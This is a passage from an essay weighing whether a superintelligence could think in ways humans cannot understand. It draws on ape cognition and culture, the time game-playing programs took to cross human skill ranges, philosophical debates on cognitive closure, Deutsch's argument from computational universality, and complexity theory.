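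The comparison was uneven in some ways. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and well into development, while the children were only two and a half. Their equal scores therefore don't show how much a growing human brain would add later, even without teaching. Humans also designed and gave the tests, though Herrmann and colleagues checked the animals' temperament and found no link with their social scores. The children did better on three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting, so Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Penn and colleagues proposed a similar idea.

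Brain size also predicts scores on such tests poorly. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains are far smaller, perform about as well as apes on a similar set of tasks. The tasks probably do not measure whatever leads to science.

### How much did culture do?

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, has defended a strong version of the cultural explanation. Tomasello and Rakoczy wrote in 2003 that if a child somehow grew up alone on a desert island, the adult's mental skills "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. People can imitate and teach, so each generation can improve on the previous generation's tools and ideas. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours* describes the enormous range of human tools as the current result of this process, and calls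 the evidence for imitation and teaching among apes weak.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich likewise thinks culture is the main explanation for the gap, and that it shaped the brain too. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021), which Henrich co-wrote, contrasts two leading theories of why humans became so clever. One is that our ancestors needed to outwit one another. The other, which Henrich favours, is that those who learned more effectively from others did better, so brains evolved to take in more culture, which in turn made more culture worth learning.

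Evidence from orangutans gives this some support. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared how well Sumatran and Bornean orangutans, two closely related species, solved problems in zoos with similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, did better. A history of learning from others may therefore improve what an animal can work out by itself, in which case brains and culture are not rival explanations.

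The timing of science also suggests that culture accounts for much of the gap between apes and humans. *Homo sapiens* had existed for at least a hundred thousand years before anyone thought of quantum mechanics, yet a baby from fifty thousand years ago could presumably learn physics if it grew up today. Rees's chimpanzee comparison is therefore unequal, because it compares an animal with almost no inherited knowledge to a person who has inherited thousands of years of it.

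But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Bostrom notes that chimpanzees remain far behind people even after intensive training by human instructors. Penn and colleagues add that people with hardly any language can often reason almost normally about causes and other people's thoughts. Bostrom also points out that hunter-gatherers in small, isolated bands have highly developed mental abilities. This is weaker evidence, because even a small band has a language and skills handed down over many generations.

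### Could it happen twice?

The ape argument is strongest if extra neurons explain most of the difference between apes and humans. A threefold increase in one quantity would then have turned an animal without mathematics into one with it, and the equivalent quantity in machines could grow by far more than that. But this is only one case. Brains have grown many times in the history of mammals, including in whales and elephants, and only one lineage went on to do science. We cannot tell from one success how often a further increase would bring a comparable gain, or whether the next one would bring any.

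The cultural evidence fits better with a threshold in the ability to learn from others. Until a species reaches it, most of what an individual discovers dies with that individual. A small improvement in this ability could carry a species across, and knowledge would then build up from one generation to the next. That would explain how a modest change in the brain had such enormous consequences. It would also make those consequences hard to repeat, because a species can start to accumulate knowledge only once. A machine that learned and remembered better than we do would be further above the same threshold, and could accumulate discoveries much faster without necessarily making any that we could not follow. The ape comparison would hold only if there were another threshold higher up, and nothing in the evidence from apes indicates one.

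If humans gained their advantage over apes mainly as groups, through accumulated culture, an AI trained on human writing cannot gain that advantage again, because it starts with much of that culture. It might gain a new advantage if many copies shared what they learned more fully than people can.

The findings fit together best if some change in the brain, perhaps in reasoning about hidden causes and other minds, made it possible to build up culture, and culture then produced most of the visible differences between apes and humans. This supports the claim that a modest change in a mind can have vast effects, and refutes the view that this is impossible. It gives much weaker support to the prediction that a further change would have equally large effects.

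### How long machines took to pass us

If the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, as on Yudkowsky's scale, an AI that improves steadily should pass from one to the other very quickly. The history of game-playing programs provides a rough check of this prediction.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described how chess programs improved in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess players have Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to a human record of 2882. A program from 1957 apparently played at about 800, though the source for that figure is weak. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no program's rating passed the human record until 2006, when one reached 2902. Programs had taken about 49 years to cross the human range. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. Programs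 therefore improved slightly more slowly within the human range, by about 43 points a year, than above it, by about 47.

Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from human beginner level to superhuman play. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. The time needed to cross the human range varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level, but only three for image classification, from untrained to trained human level.

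This record changed some people's minds. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* is by a blogger who had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing until Grace's data pointed the other way. The scale poorly predicts how fast programs improved at chess and Go. But the time this took also depended on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem, and each program played only one game, so their history is weak evidence about the pace of today's general-purpose models.

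It also doesn't settle whether Einstein's brain is close to the village idiot's. A chess beginner and a world champion have brains of nearly the same design, but they can end up some 2,000 rating points apart, largely because of training. The beginner could gain many hundreds of points through study. If researchers compared only people who had trained equally hard, the human range would be narrower and a machine would cross it faster.

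## Could there be ideas that no human can understand?

Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond chimpanzees. Observation alone can't settle this, because people cannot study the limits of their own minds from outside, as they can a chimpanzee's. Philosophers have instead asked what kind of limit a mind could have, and whether it makes sense to talk of ideas that nobody like us could form. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether some truths are "ineffable for us", meaning that humans are in principle incapable of representing them in thought or language. The term excludes truths that people haven't found yet and facts about regions beyond the visible universe, which any observer in our position would miss, however intelligent.

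### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Children learn human languages easily because their minds are biologically built for languages of a certain type, so they could not learn other possible languages as easily. Chomsky therefore expects our ability to explain the world to have fixed limits too, "like any other natural object" (quoted in Demircioglu, 2016, *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*).

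In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor made the more general claim that any mind with a fixed structure can have only the thoughts its structure allows, so every such mind, including ours, is bounded. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), Fodor even held that people are born with every concept they will ever express, so Aristotle had the concept of an electron but never used it. On that view, we could never understand an idea that required a concept we weren't born with.

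But a fixed structure doesn't have to leave out anything important. The fixed system of ten digits is enough to write every whole number, however large. It isn't enough to write out most of the numbers between 0 and 1, because their decimals go on for ever without a pattern. Fodor's argument makes it likely that human thought has some boundary, but doesn't establish whether any truths lie outside it. David Deutsch, who calls humans universal explainers, thinks that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

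### A candidate mystery

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Armadillo minds are closed to arithmetic, and monkey minds are presumably closed to electrons. Electrons are still real, just as ultraviolet light is real even though we can't see it.

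He describes a "Humean mind", named after David Hume, to show that closure need not come from a lack of brainpower. Every idea in this mind is a copy of something it has perceived. It could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. It would never find out, however fast it thought, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and therefore cannot think about.

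McGinn believes that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, but that we have no way to form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. When we examine the brain, we find things arranged in space, such as cells and currents, and he holds that no spatial property could make the link intelligible. He thinks we can't infer the missing property from what we perceive either, because we form concepts of unseen things by extending what we have seen, as when we imagine a molecule as a very small object. He also argues that explaining physical observations of the brain would only require more physical properties, so those observations would never lead us to the missing one.

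If this is right, more of the same kind of thinking could not close the gap, even in principle. McGinn says in a footnote that our descendants will still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes become, so long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. The missing theory might even be simple. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, Fodor distinguishes between not being smart enough and being "smart in the wrong way", though he suspects that these might come to the same thing. For a superintelligence they would differ, because a million copies of a human mind, or one human mind running a million times faster, would still be smart in the same wrong way.

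The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists relied heavily on mathematics to arrive at quantum states, rather than imagining smaller versions of things they had seen. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts seem tied to neither perception nor introspection. He suggests that a mind that thought about brains and experience with concepts like these might solve the problem easily. But people already do mathematics, so he needs to explain why they could not think about brains and experience that way too. His reason is that our concepts of the physical world start from perception, but modern physics makes it doubtful that this restricts us much.

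### Asking without being able to answer

Dennett accepts that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding, but he thinks the comparison with animals doesn't support the idea. A monkey can't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the open questions about consciousness. A convincing case for closure would need a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. The Humean mind is such a creature, but it is imaginary.

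Dennett adds that people rarely think with their brains alone. Nobody could master calculus without pencil and paper or something like them, and language itself is a tool that greatly extends what a brain can do. He also uses Chomsky's and Fodor's own work against them. Both hold that people can in principle understand an infinite number of sentences, so Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that best express the answer.

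Being able to form infinitely many sentences may still not let humans express every idea. Someone who knew only whole numbers would have infinitely many of them and could ask which number gives 1 when doubled, but no whole number does. Like mathematicians, though, that person could define one half as a pair of whole numbers, 1 and 2, with rules for adding and multiplying such pairs. So the concepts a mind can build from its first ones matter more than how many it starts with, and nobody has shown a limit to the concepts humans can build.

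Demircioglu defends the comparison with animals as a reason to think it plausible that human minds have blind spots. The argument resembles Thomas Reid's that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they have sunlight and moons. Monkey and human minds are both products of evolution, with particular strengths and weaknesses, so ours could well have blind spots too. He also argues that some animal closure has nothing to do with language or questions, and that Dennett's objection doesn't affect it. Besides, asking a question takes very little understanding. Anybody can ask what physicists mean by "space-time", which counts as a question about space-time, but they may be no closer to understanding it. And even if people could answer every question they can ask, there might be others they can't ask.

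McGinn's later essay *Interrogative Closure* suggests that people can ask some questions only badly, like a child who asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. He suspects that how the brain "produces" consciousness is one of these questions, because "produces" is borrowed from other subjects and may not fit. This answers Dennett, but it makes the theory harder to test. If being able to ask a question doesn't suggest that we could understand the answer, very little except the answer itself could count against closure.

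### Nine-year-olds and superior beings

Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) gives an example closer to what Dennett asked for. Nagel rejects the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. What we could "possibly" conceive includes things we cannot conceive of yet but could later. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) gives the example of a person who has never seen snow and cannot yet conceive of it falling, but could after seeing it. Against the thesis, Nagel describes people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can talk and ask questions but will never understand some things that others do. He then imagines beings as far above him as he is above these people. Such beings might conceive of things that we cannot.

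If the superior beings did not exist, the world would still have the features they would have understood, but nobody could understand those features. Likewise, if everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, a person who said that some truths were beyond people like them would be right. Nagel thinks the opposite view, that our capacity for thought limits what the universe contains, "seems crazily self-important".

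Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison than the monkey because they share a language with us and can be puzzled. One of them could ask why nothing travels faster than light and never be able to follow the answer. But Nagel stipulates that they cannot learn it. We would need experiments to find out how much a real person with such a disability could learn from decades of patient teaching. These people are also human, so they do not differ from us in the way a superior being would. The case therefore shows that the idea of closure makes sense, but not that it applies to us.

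### Could a set of concepts be wholly untranslatable?

Nagel's main opponent is the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is a whole system of concepts through which a person, a culture or an alien might see the world. Davidson holds that different schemes require languages that cannot be translated into each other, and asks what could convince us that we had met such a language.

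If a creature made elaborate noises that no one could translate, we could treat them as speech only by crediting the creature with detailed beliefs and intentions. Davidson doubts that we could do this without translating its words. An interpreter would not help. If someone from Saturn, whose language we understood, claimed to be translating a language from Pluto that we could not translate, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

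We would therefore need some other sign that the creature had concepts. One suggestion is that a conceptual scheme organises the world or our experience of it. But organising something means arranging the things in it, as a person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts. If we can identify the things the alien scheme arranges, we already share many of its concepts and can begin to translate. Another suggestion is that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson holds that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

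Davidson next denies that we understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to produce a statement like this for every sentence in it: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into our own language. Without a translation we could not complete the statement, and Davidson concludes that we would not understand what it meant to call the sentence true.

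Davidson treats partial failures of translation separately. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, the friend has either mistaken the boat or uses the word differently. We can tell which only because we agree with the friend about most other things. An interpreter must always start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, so Davidson thinks nobody could ever have grounds for saying that another speaker's concepts were radically unlike ours.

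This argument counts against the idea that a superintelligent machine's thoughts would have nothing in common with ours. A machine that designed bridges and medicines would deal with the same steel and the same cells as we do, so an interpreter could start there. The argument is much weaker against a machine that has most of our concepts and some others besides. Davidson himself says we can make sense of failures of translation if they are local enough. He also sets aside, in a brief parenthesis, cases where translation works in only one direction. Yet we can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, while they cannot translate a textbook on relativity. If a machine spoke perfect English and sometimes said things that nobody could translate, its English would be a good reason to think that the rest meant something too. AI models may offer a different kind of evidence, since researchers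 can study their internal representations directly.

Nagel replies that Davidson is an idealist who lets the limits of our thought decide what can exist. Edward objects that Nagel never addresses the appeal to Tarski, but the example of the nine-year-olds suggests an answer. They could not state in their own language what would make the equations of relativity true, yet the equations are true. Tarski's requirement concerns what we need to set out a theory of truth for a language. It doesn't follow that a sentence we cannot translate is not true.

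Edward also thinks that Davidson can escape the charge of idealism, and gives the example of a child who knows the rules of chess. Two players explain to the child that one of them can force checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word of the explanation but cannot follow it. Likewise, every truth might be translatable into English even though some are beyond our understanding.

Edward stipulates that the child will never understand. With notes, though, the child might be able to confirm the claim. If the losing side has thirty possible replies at each of its three turns, there are at most 27,000 lines of play to check. At a minute each, this would take 450 hours, and the child could then be sure of the result without ever seeing the plan as a whole. So the example shows a practical gap more clearly than a gap in principle.

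### Inventing, learning and using an idea

People debating whether some ideas are beyond human understanding often conflate three failures. A person may be unable to form a concept without help, unable to learn it from any teacher, or able to use it correctly without grasping it.

Millions of people have learned calculus, though very few could have invented it. McGinn's argument is mostly about how people might discover the property that explains consciousness on their own. He even says that we would no longer be puzzled if God offered it to us "on a plate", though he thinks such a gift is impossible. If he is wrong about its being impossible, a superintelligence that had found the explanation might be able to teach it to us, even if we could never have discovered it ourselves.

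Being unable to learn an idea would be much more serious. On Nagel's account, the nine-year-olds could hear the best explanation of relativity and still not understand it. A concept that no human could learn, even from the best teacher, would be a clear case of a gap in principle. None of these philosophers shows that such a concept exists.

People might be able to use an idea even if they can never grasp it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish representing the world correctly from intuitively grasping the theory that does so. Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. The idea may never feel natural, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe such particles accurately. A false theory can also be intuitive, as many people found the theory that the sun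 goes round the Earth. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of arguing that the true theory of consciousness would always baffle us and then concluding that we could never have it.

The criticism applies to part of McGinn's argument. He asks readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove their sense of mystery, and predicts that they will fail, but a true theory might leave that sense in place. He also argues that we have no way to form the concept we would need, and distinguishing between having a theory and finding it intuitive does not answer that. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they have not shown that the human mind has no such limits.

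Physicists also use quantum mechanics without fully understanding it, but this is a mild case, because they can extend the theory and explain where it applies. An engineer who used a formula supplied by a machine, with no idea why it worked, would understand far less. The engineer could check the results but would have trouble predicting when the formula would fail.

### Are people closed to anything, and would another mind be open?

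Nagel's example of people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine gives good reason to think that some ideas could be beyond all human understanding. Davidson's argument casts doubt on concepts that share nothing with ours, but it is compatible with a mind that has our concepts and more. Even Dennett grants that ideas no human can understand are possible in principle.

It is much less clear that anything is actually beyond human understanding. Consciousness is the best-developed candidate, but the case for it depends on a doubtful account of how scientists form new concepts. McGinn calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He has not given up the view that people cannot understand it, which he calls the "least implausible explanation" in *Letter from Robert K* (McGinn 2026).

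We might also have blind spots that we would never notice. In *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (Blog of the APA, 2017), Hofweber suggests that whenever we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and whenever we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. Similarly, adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers gives only whole numbers, so we could do all three without discovering fractions. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), he concludes that this should make us humble about metaphysics but not about ordinary inquiry. If he is right, neither we nor a machine that knew the hidden facts would need them to explain a disease or an engine failure. McGinn would also be wrong to think that consciousness, a fact we know well, has an explanation we cannot represent.

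A superintelligence might also be unable to understand ideas that are closed to humans. McGinn calls closure relative if some other kind of mind could solve the problem, and absolute if no possible mind could. He thinks most closure is relative but leaves the question open for consciousness. A mind that succeeded where we fail would have to form concepts very differently from us, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't require that. A superintelligence could also be closed to ideas that humans understand. McGinn holds that nobody can conceive of a type of experience without having it, so a machine that felt nothing could not know what pain is like, even if it treated pain better than any human doctor.

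Fodor asked how an explanation of consciousness that made sense only to God would differ from having no explanation at all. If the explanation made sense only to a machine, people could be able to check for a difference. The machine might predict that a new drug would produce an experience nobody had had before, and describe how it would compare with familiar ones. Volunteers could take the drug and report whether the description was right. A long run of successes would be evidence that the machine understood something we did not.

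## Does the universality of computation rule out a difference in kind?

Rees and McGinn suspect that human minds cannot grasp some truths. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, disagrees and bases much of his case on the theory of computation. If his argument works, a superintelligence could think faster and know more than people, but it could not have ideas that people were inherently unable to understand.

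### Deutsch's argument

A machine is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of simple rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other if its tape held a description of that other machine. Modern computers are universal, except that they have finite memory and eventually break down. Deutsch told Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that even the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer.

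Deutsch made his case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and later in interviews. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from 2022, asked him why he expects AGIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. By an AGI Deutsch means a machine capable of every kind of thinking that people do, which is a higher bar than matching one typical person at most tasks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

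1. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, by computation of Turing's kind, and a universal computer can do all of it.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. So the hardware of another mind can be better than ours only in speed and memory.
4. People can extend both with technology. They have done so with writing and computers, and may one day do so with brain implants.
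5. People can also create explanations, and they can explain anything that has an explanation.
6. So no being could understand something that people are inherently unable to understand.

Steps 1 to 4 are about hardware and have strong support. Turing proved that universal machines exist. Step 1 includes the further claim that nothing in nature, including a brain, can compute what such a machine cannot. This is a claim about physics that his proof doesn't cover, but nobody has found a counterexample. Quantum computers aren't one, since an ordinary computer can simulate them, though it may take far longer.

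The hardware steps also answer part of Bostrom's argument that a machine might have specialised circuits that no human has. Deutsch considers a person born without whatever part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight. That part can only be a piece of computing machinery that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could take its place and give the person the missing ability. By the same reasoning, people could in principle add any useful circuit that a machine had.

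### Why universal hardware is not enough

Step 5 doesn't follow from the steps before it, as Deutsch's own remarks about animals show. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked him whether a superintelligent alien might have as little success teaching us as we would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken certainly has too little memory. But he guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge of how to learn a language and create explanations, though the chimpanzee has no way to get that knowledge short of surgery on its neurons.

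If so, a chimpanzee can have good enough hardware for quantum mechanics and still never understand it, because it lacks the right program. People might be in the same position relative to a superintelligence. With some extra memory, our brains might be able to hold its way of thinking, yet we might be unable to learn it. Deutsch therefore needs step 5 to establish that the human program, unlike the chimpanzee's, has no such limits.

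His book defends step 5 by attacking the alternative, that people might be unable to understand something even with more speed and memory. He argues that the world would then not be explicable. He calls this idea "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", and adds that anyone who accepts a realm only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the myth of Persephone. But an explanation that only a superhuman could understand would still be an explanation, so the world would still be explicable, though not entirely by us.

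In a better argument, Deutsch told Patel that a theory that something is impossible should explain why. Without an explanation, the claim that some problem is beyond us is a mere assertion, like the claim that a robot reciting prepared lines has secretly replaced Patel. Mathematicians have given such explanations for some questions by proving that no procedure can answer them. Even these results limit understanding less than they seem to. If a law of physics contained a function *f* that nobody could compute, Deutsch says, physicists could still write down *f(x)* and study its properties.

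This is a fair demand to make of Rees, who offers only a hunch. McGinn does explain why he thinks consciousness is beyond us, so his argument needs a separate answer. The demand also applies to step 5. Deutsch suggests that humans became universal explainers in a single jump, as computers became universal, but he concedes in the book that we have "little explanation" of the abilities involved and that he only tentatively assumes they arrive together. He told Patel that his belief that all interesting problems are soluble is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. Step 5 is therefore a conjecture that the theory of computation does not prove.

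### Why do people differ so much?

Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He cited a national survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If people are universal explainers, he argued, these adults should be able to learn quantum computing and even invent it.

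Deutsch answered that they could learn it. Some people have brain damage that limits what they can do, but he thinks a problem affecting a quarter of the population must lie in software, meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak when they were forced to move to a foreign country. Someone who grew up without the habits of scientific thought would have to learn much more than a language, but he thinks nothing in their brain would prevent it.

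Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised by different families correlate at about 0.8, which he said is about as close as one person's scores on different days. That suggests differences in IQ lie partly in the brain. Deutsch replied that such studies cannot control for everything. Parents might unconsciously treat children with some unnoticed trait differently, and identical twins would share that trait. Patel found it odd that researchers had failed to identify a trait that parents respond to so reliably. In Walker's discussion, the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise said that genetic differences account for a surprisingly large part of the variation in almost every measurable psychological trait.

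The twin evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary differences in ability come entirely from learning and motivation. But step 5 could still be true, because people might inherit differences in mental speed or memory that affect their test scores and how much they learn in a lifetime, but not what they could eventually understand. Even if healthy people stopped making progress on an idea despite decades of good teaching, Deutsch could say that the teaching had not prepared them properly.

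His exception for brain damage is a bigger problem for his argument. If some damaged human brains cannot support explanation, a brain must meet some condition for its owner to be a universal explainer. The theory of computation does not specify that condition, so it cannot rule out a further condition that human brains fail to meet.

### Finite memory

Another objection, from a commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. The commenter argued that limited memory also limits which theories a person can consider, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality.

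Another commenter replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which is also Deutsch's answer. If a brain can hold 100 gigabytes and an alien's theory takes up a terabyte, people can write some of it down or, one day, add memory to their brains. The universe may set a final limit on memory, but that limit would apply to every other mind too.

Notes help, as Dennett argued, but writing a theory down doesn't bring its parts together in anyone's head. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The commenters pointed out that Einstein could use what he had written because the important points went back into his brain, where he could reason with them. If a theory had too many important points to consider together, and nobody could summarise them, people might be able to check every page and still not understand the whole. No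 one knows whether any true theory is like that, though scientists have so far been very good at replacing long lists of facts with short laws.

### Computing without understanding

Working through a computation by hand makes the gap between computing and understanding clearer. Suppose a language model uses a trillion operations to produce one word. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to produce that word, and about 9.5 million years to produce a reply of 300 words.

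More people could speed this up. Split among eight billion people, the trillion operations come to 125 each, or about two minutes' work. It would actually take much longer, because many operations depend on the results of others and people would have to pass numbers to each other. People also make mistakes. Even one per million operations would mean a million errors in computing a single word, so the workers would have to repeat each step and compare results. Given enough time, they could still produce exactly the word that the model would.

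But they would not learn why the model produced it. Someone could do the entire calculation without knowing that the numbers stood for words, or which language the words were in. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case, the "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle used it to argue that computers do not understand language. Here it supports only the more modest point that the person does not understand Chinese, even if the whole system of person, rules and paper does.

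A commenter in the same discussion applied this to childhood. He says he could have learned in kindergarten to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the rules for combining "true" and "false" on which computer circuits are based, and so could have carried out any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and could not have worked out a rule again if he forgot it. A person can also understand a computation without being able to carry it out. The values of the Ackermann function grow so fast that even A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. A student can learn the definition in a few minutes and see why the values grow, but nobody will ever write out A(5, 5) in full.

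The child eventually grew up and learned what the symbols were for, so his case shows a delay rather than a permanent limit. Nagel's imaginary people with a permanent mental age of nine fit the objection better. They could follow the rules of a Turing machine with pencil and paper, which would make them computationally universal, yet by stipulation they will never understand relativity. A mind can therefore be universal in Turing's sense without being a universal explainer.

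Defenders of Deutsch point out that he never equated the ability to explain with the ability to compute. In his book, he treats explaining as something more, which is why he needs both halves of the argument. This answers the objection, but it also means that Turing's work can lend very little support to step 5.

### Would an augmented human still be human?

Brain implants are supposed to close any remaining gap. The commenter who described his kindergarten self accepts that his future self could come to understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain and the new parts came to feel like part of his mind. But he doubts that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a short 2025 critique of Deutsch, argues that this much augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it would not show that human intelligence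 is universal.

Deutsch sees implants as one more step in a process that began with language and writing. He told Harris that better programs would "not be qualitatively any different from us", and would differ only in speed, memory and the quality of their knowledge. If an implant only lets someone think faster and remember more, we can reasonably say that the same person now understands more.

Deutsch's own chimpanzee example is a reason not to extend this argument to every implant. He thinks surgeons could in principle rewire a chimpanzee's neurons to give it a human program, and that it would then effectively be a person. Few people would conclude that chimpanzees can understand physics. Similarly, if people could understand a superintelligence's ideas only after such surgery, that would not show that humans can understand them. So an implant that only stores more or runs faster supports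 Deutsch's claim, but one that supplies a new way of thinking does not. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because an implant might do both, and nobody has built one that does either on anything like this scale.

### Computable but out of reach

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argued that philosophers should pay more attention to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Philosophers have learned from Turing which problems a machine can solve at all. But nearly all the problems people care about are computable, so what matters is whether anyone can solve them in the time available.

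Complexity theorists ask how the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If the number of steps grows like *n*², where *n* is the size of the problem, doubling the size makes the work four times as long. If it grows like 2ⁿ, adding just one to the size doubles the work. A computer that does a billion steps per second would need these times:

| Size of problem (*n*) | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
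|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 millionths of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |

Theorists call the first kind of growth polynomial and the second exponential. They usually treat polynomial methods as feasible and exponential ones as infeasible. The rule has exceptions, since a method that takes *n* to the power of 10,000 steps is polynomial but hopeless in practice, but Aaronson says it has proved reliable for the methods people use.

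One of his examples is a procedure for finding mathematical proofs. To learn whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, each written as a 0 or a 1, a computer could check every possible string. It would eventually find the proof if there was one. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number with 302 digits, and the stars would burn out long before the computer had checked them all. The logician Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter that a much faster method might exist, and that if it did, machines could take over most of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

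Aaronson concludes that such gaps are "usually so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. In Deutsch's argument, then, "only speed and memory" can cover differences of any size. Deutsch doesn't deny this. He told Patel that people could not solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe.

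A machine that converses by lookup is another example of something possible in principle but not in practice. According to The Kurzweil Library's *How computational complexity will revolutionize philosophy*, a summary of Aaronson's essay, a machine could in principle hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. The table would need an entry for every possible conversation up to that point. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters using 30 different characters, and around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. The table would match an intelligent speaker without doing any thinking. If we ignore how much time and memory a computation needs, we therefore also ignore much of what makes a mind intelligent, which is its ability to find good answers without trying everything.

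The sociologist Harry Collins, who is on the opposite side of the AI debate, makes a similar distinction. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he doubts that AI can make genuine scientific discoveries, but accepts that in closed settings such as chess, Go or calculation, computers can find things that humans cannot, because humans lack the endurance, speed or calculating power.

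### Speed against better methods

Exponential growth limits superintelligences too. A computer a million times faster than the one in the table would still need 40 million years to solve the problem of size 100 with the same method. Because a million is roughly 2²⁰, the extra speed would only let it solve problems about 20 units larger in the same time.

A better method can make far more difference. Imagine someone who can multiply only by repeated addition. To multiply two 20-digit numbers, they would need at least 10 billion billion additions, which would take more than 300 billion years at one per second. A schoolchild who knows long multiplication needs about 400 small multiplications and some addition, and could finish in an afternoon. The person who adds could in principle reach every answer the child can, so the two are equivalent in computability theory. In practice, that person can't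 do the task at all, although the child could teach them the method within a few weeks.

A superintelligence might have methods that are as far ahead of ours as long multiplication is of repeated addition. The gap would close if it could teach them to us. Otherwise we would be left with our slower methods, which work in principle but may be too slow to use. Complexity theory therefore makes it most urgent to know whether people can learn any idea that another mind could have, which step 5 was meant to settle.

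There may also be problems for which no fast method exists. The best-known question in the field, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Aaronson compares a "yes" to a world in which everyone who could appreciate a great symphony could compose one. When he wrote, nobody had proved the answer, but almost all complexity theorists assumed it was "no". If they are right, even a superintelligence could not solve some large problems whose solutions people could easily check.

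### Which gaps does the argument close?

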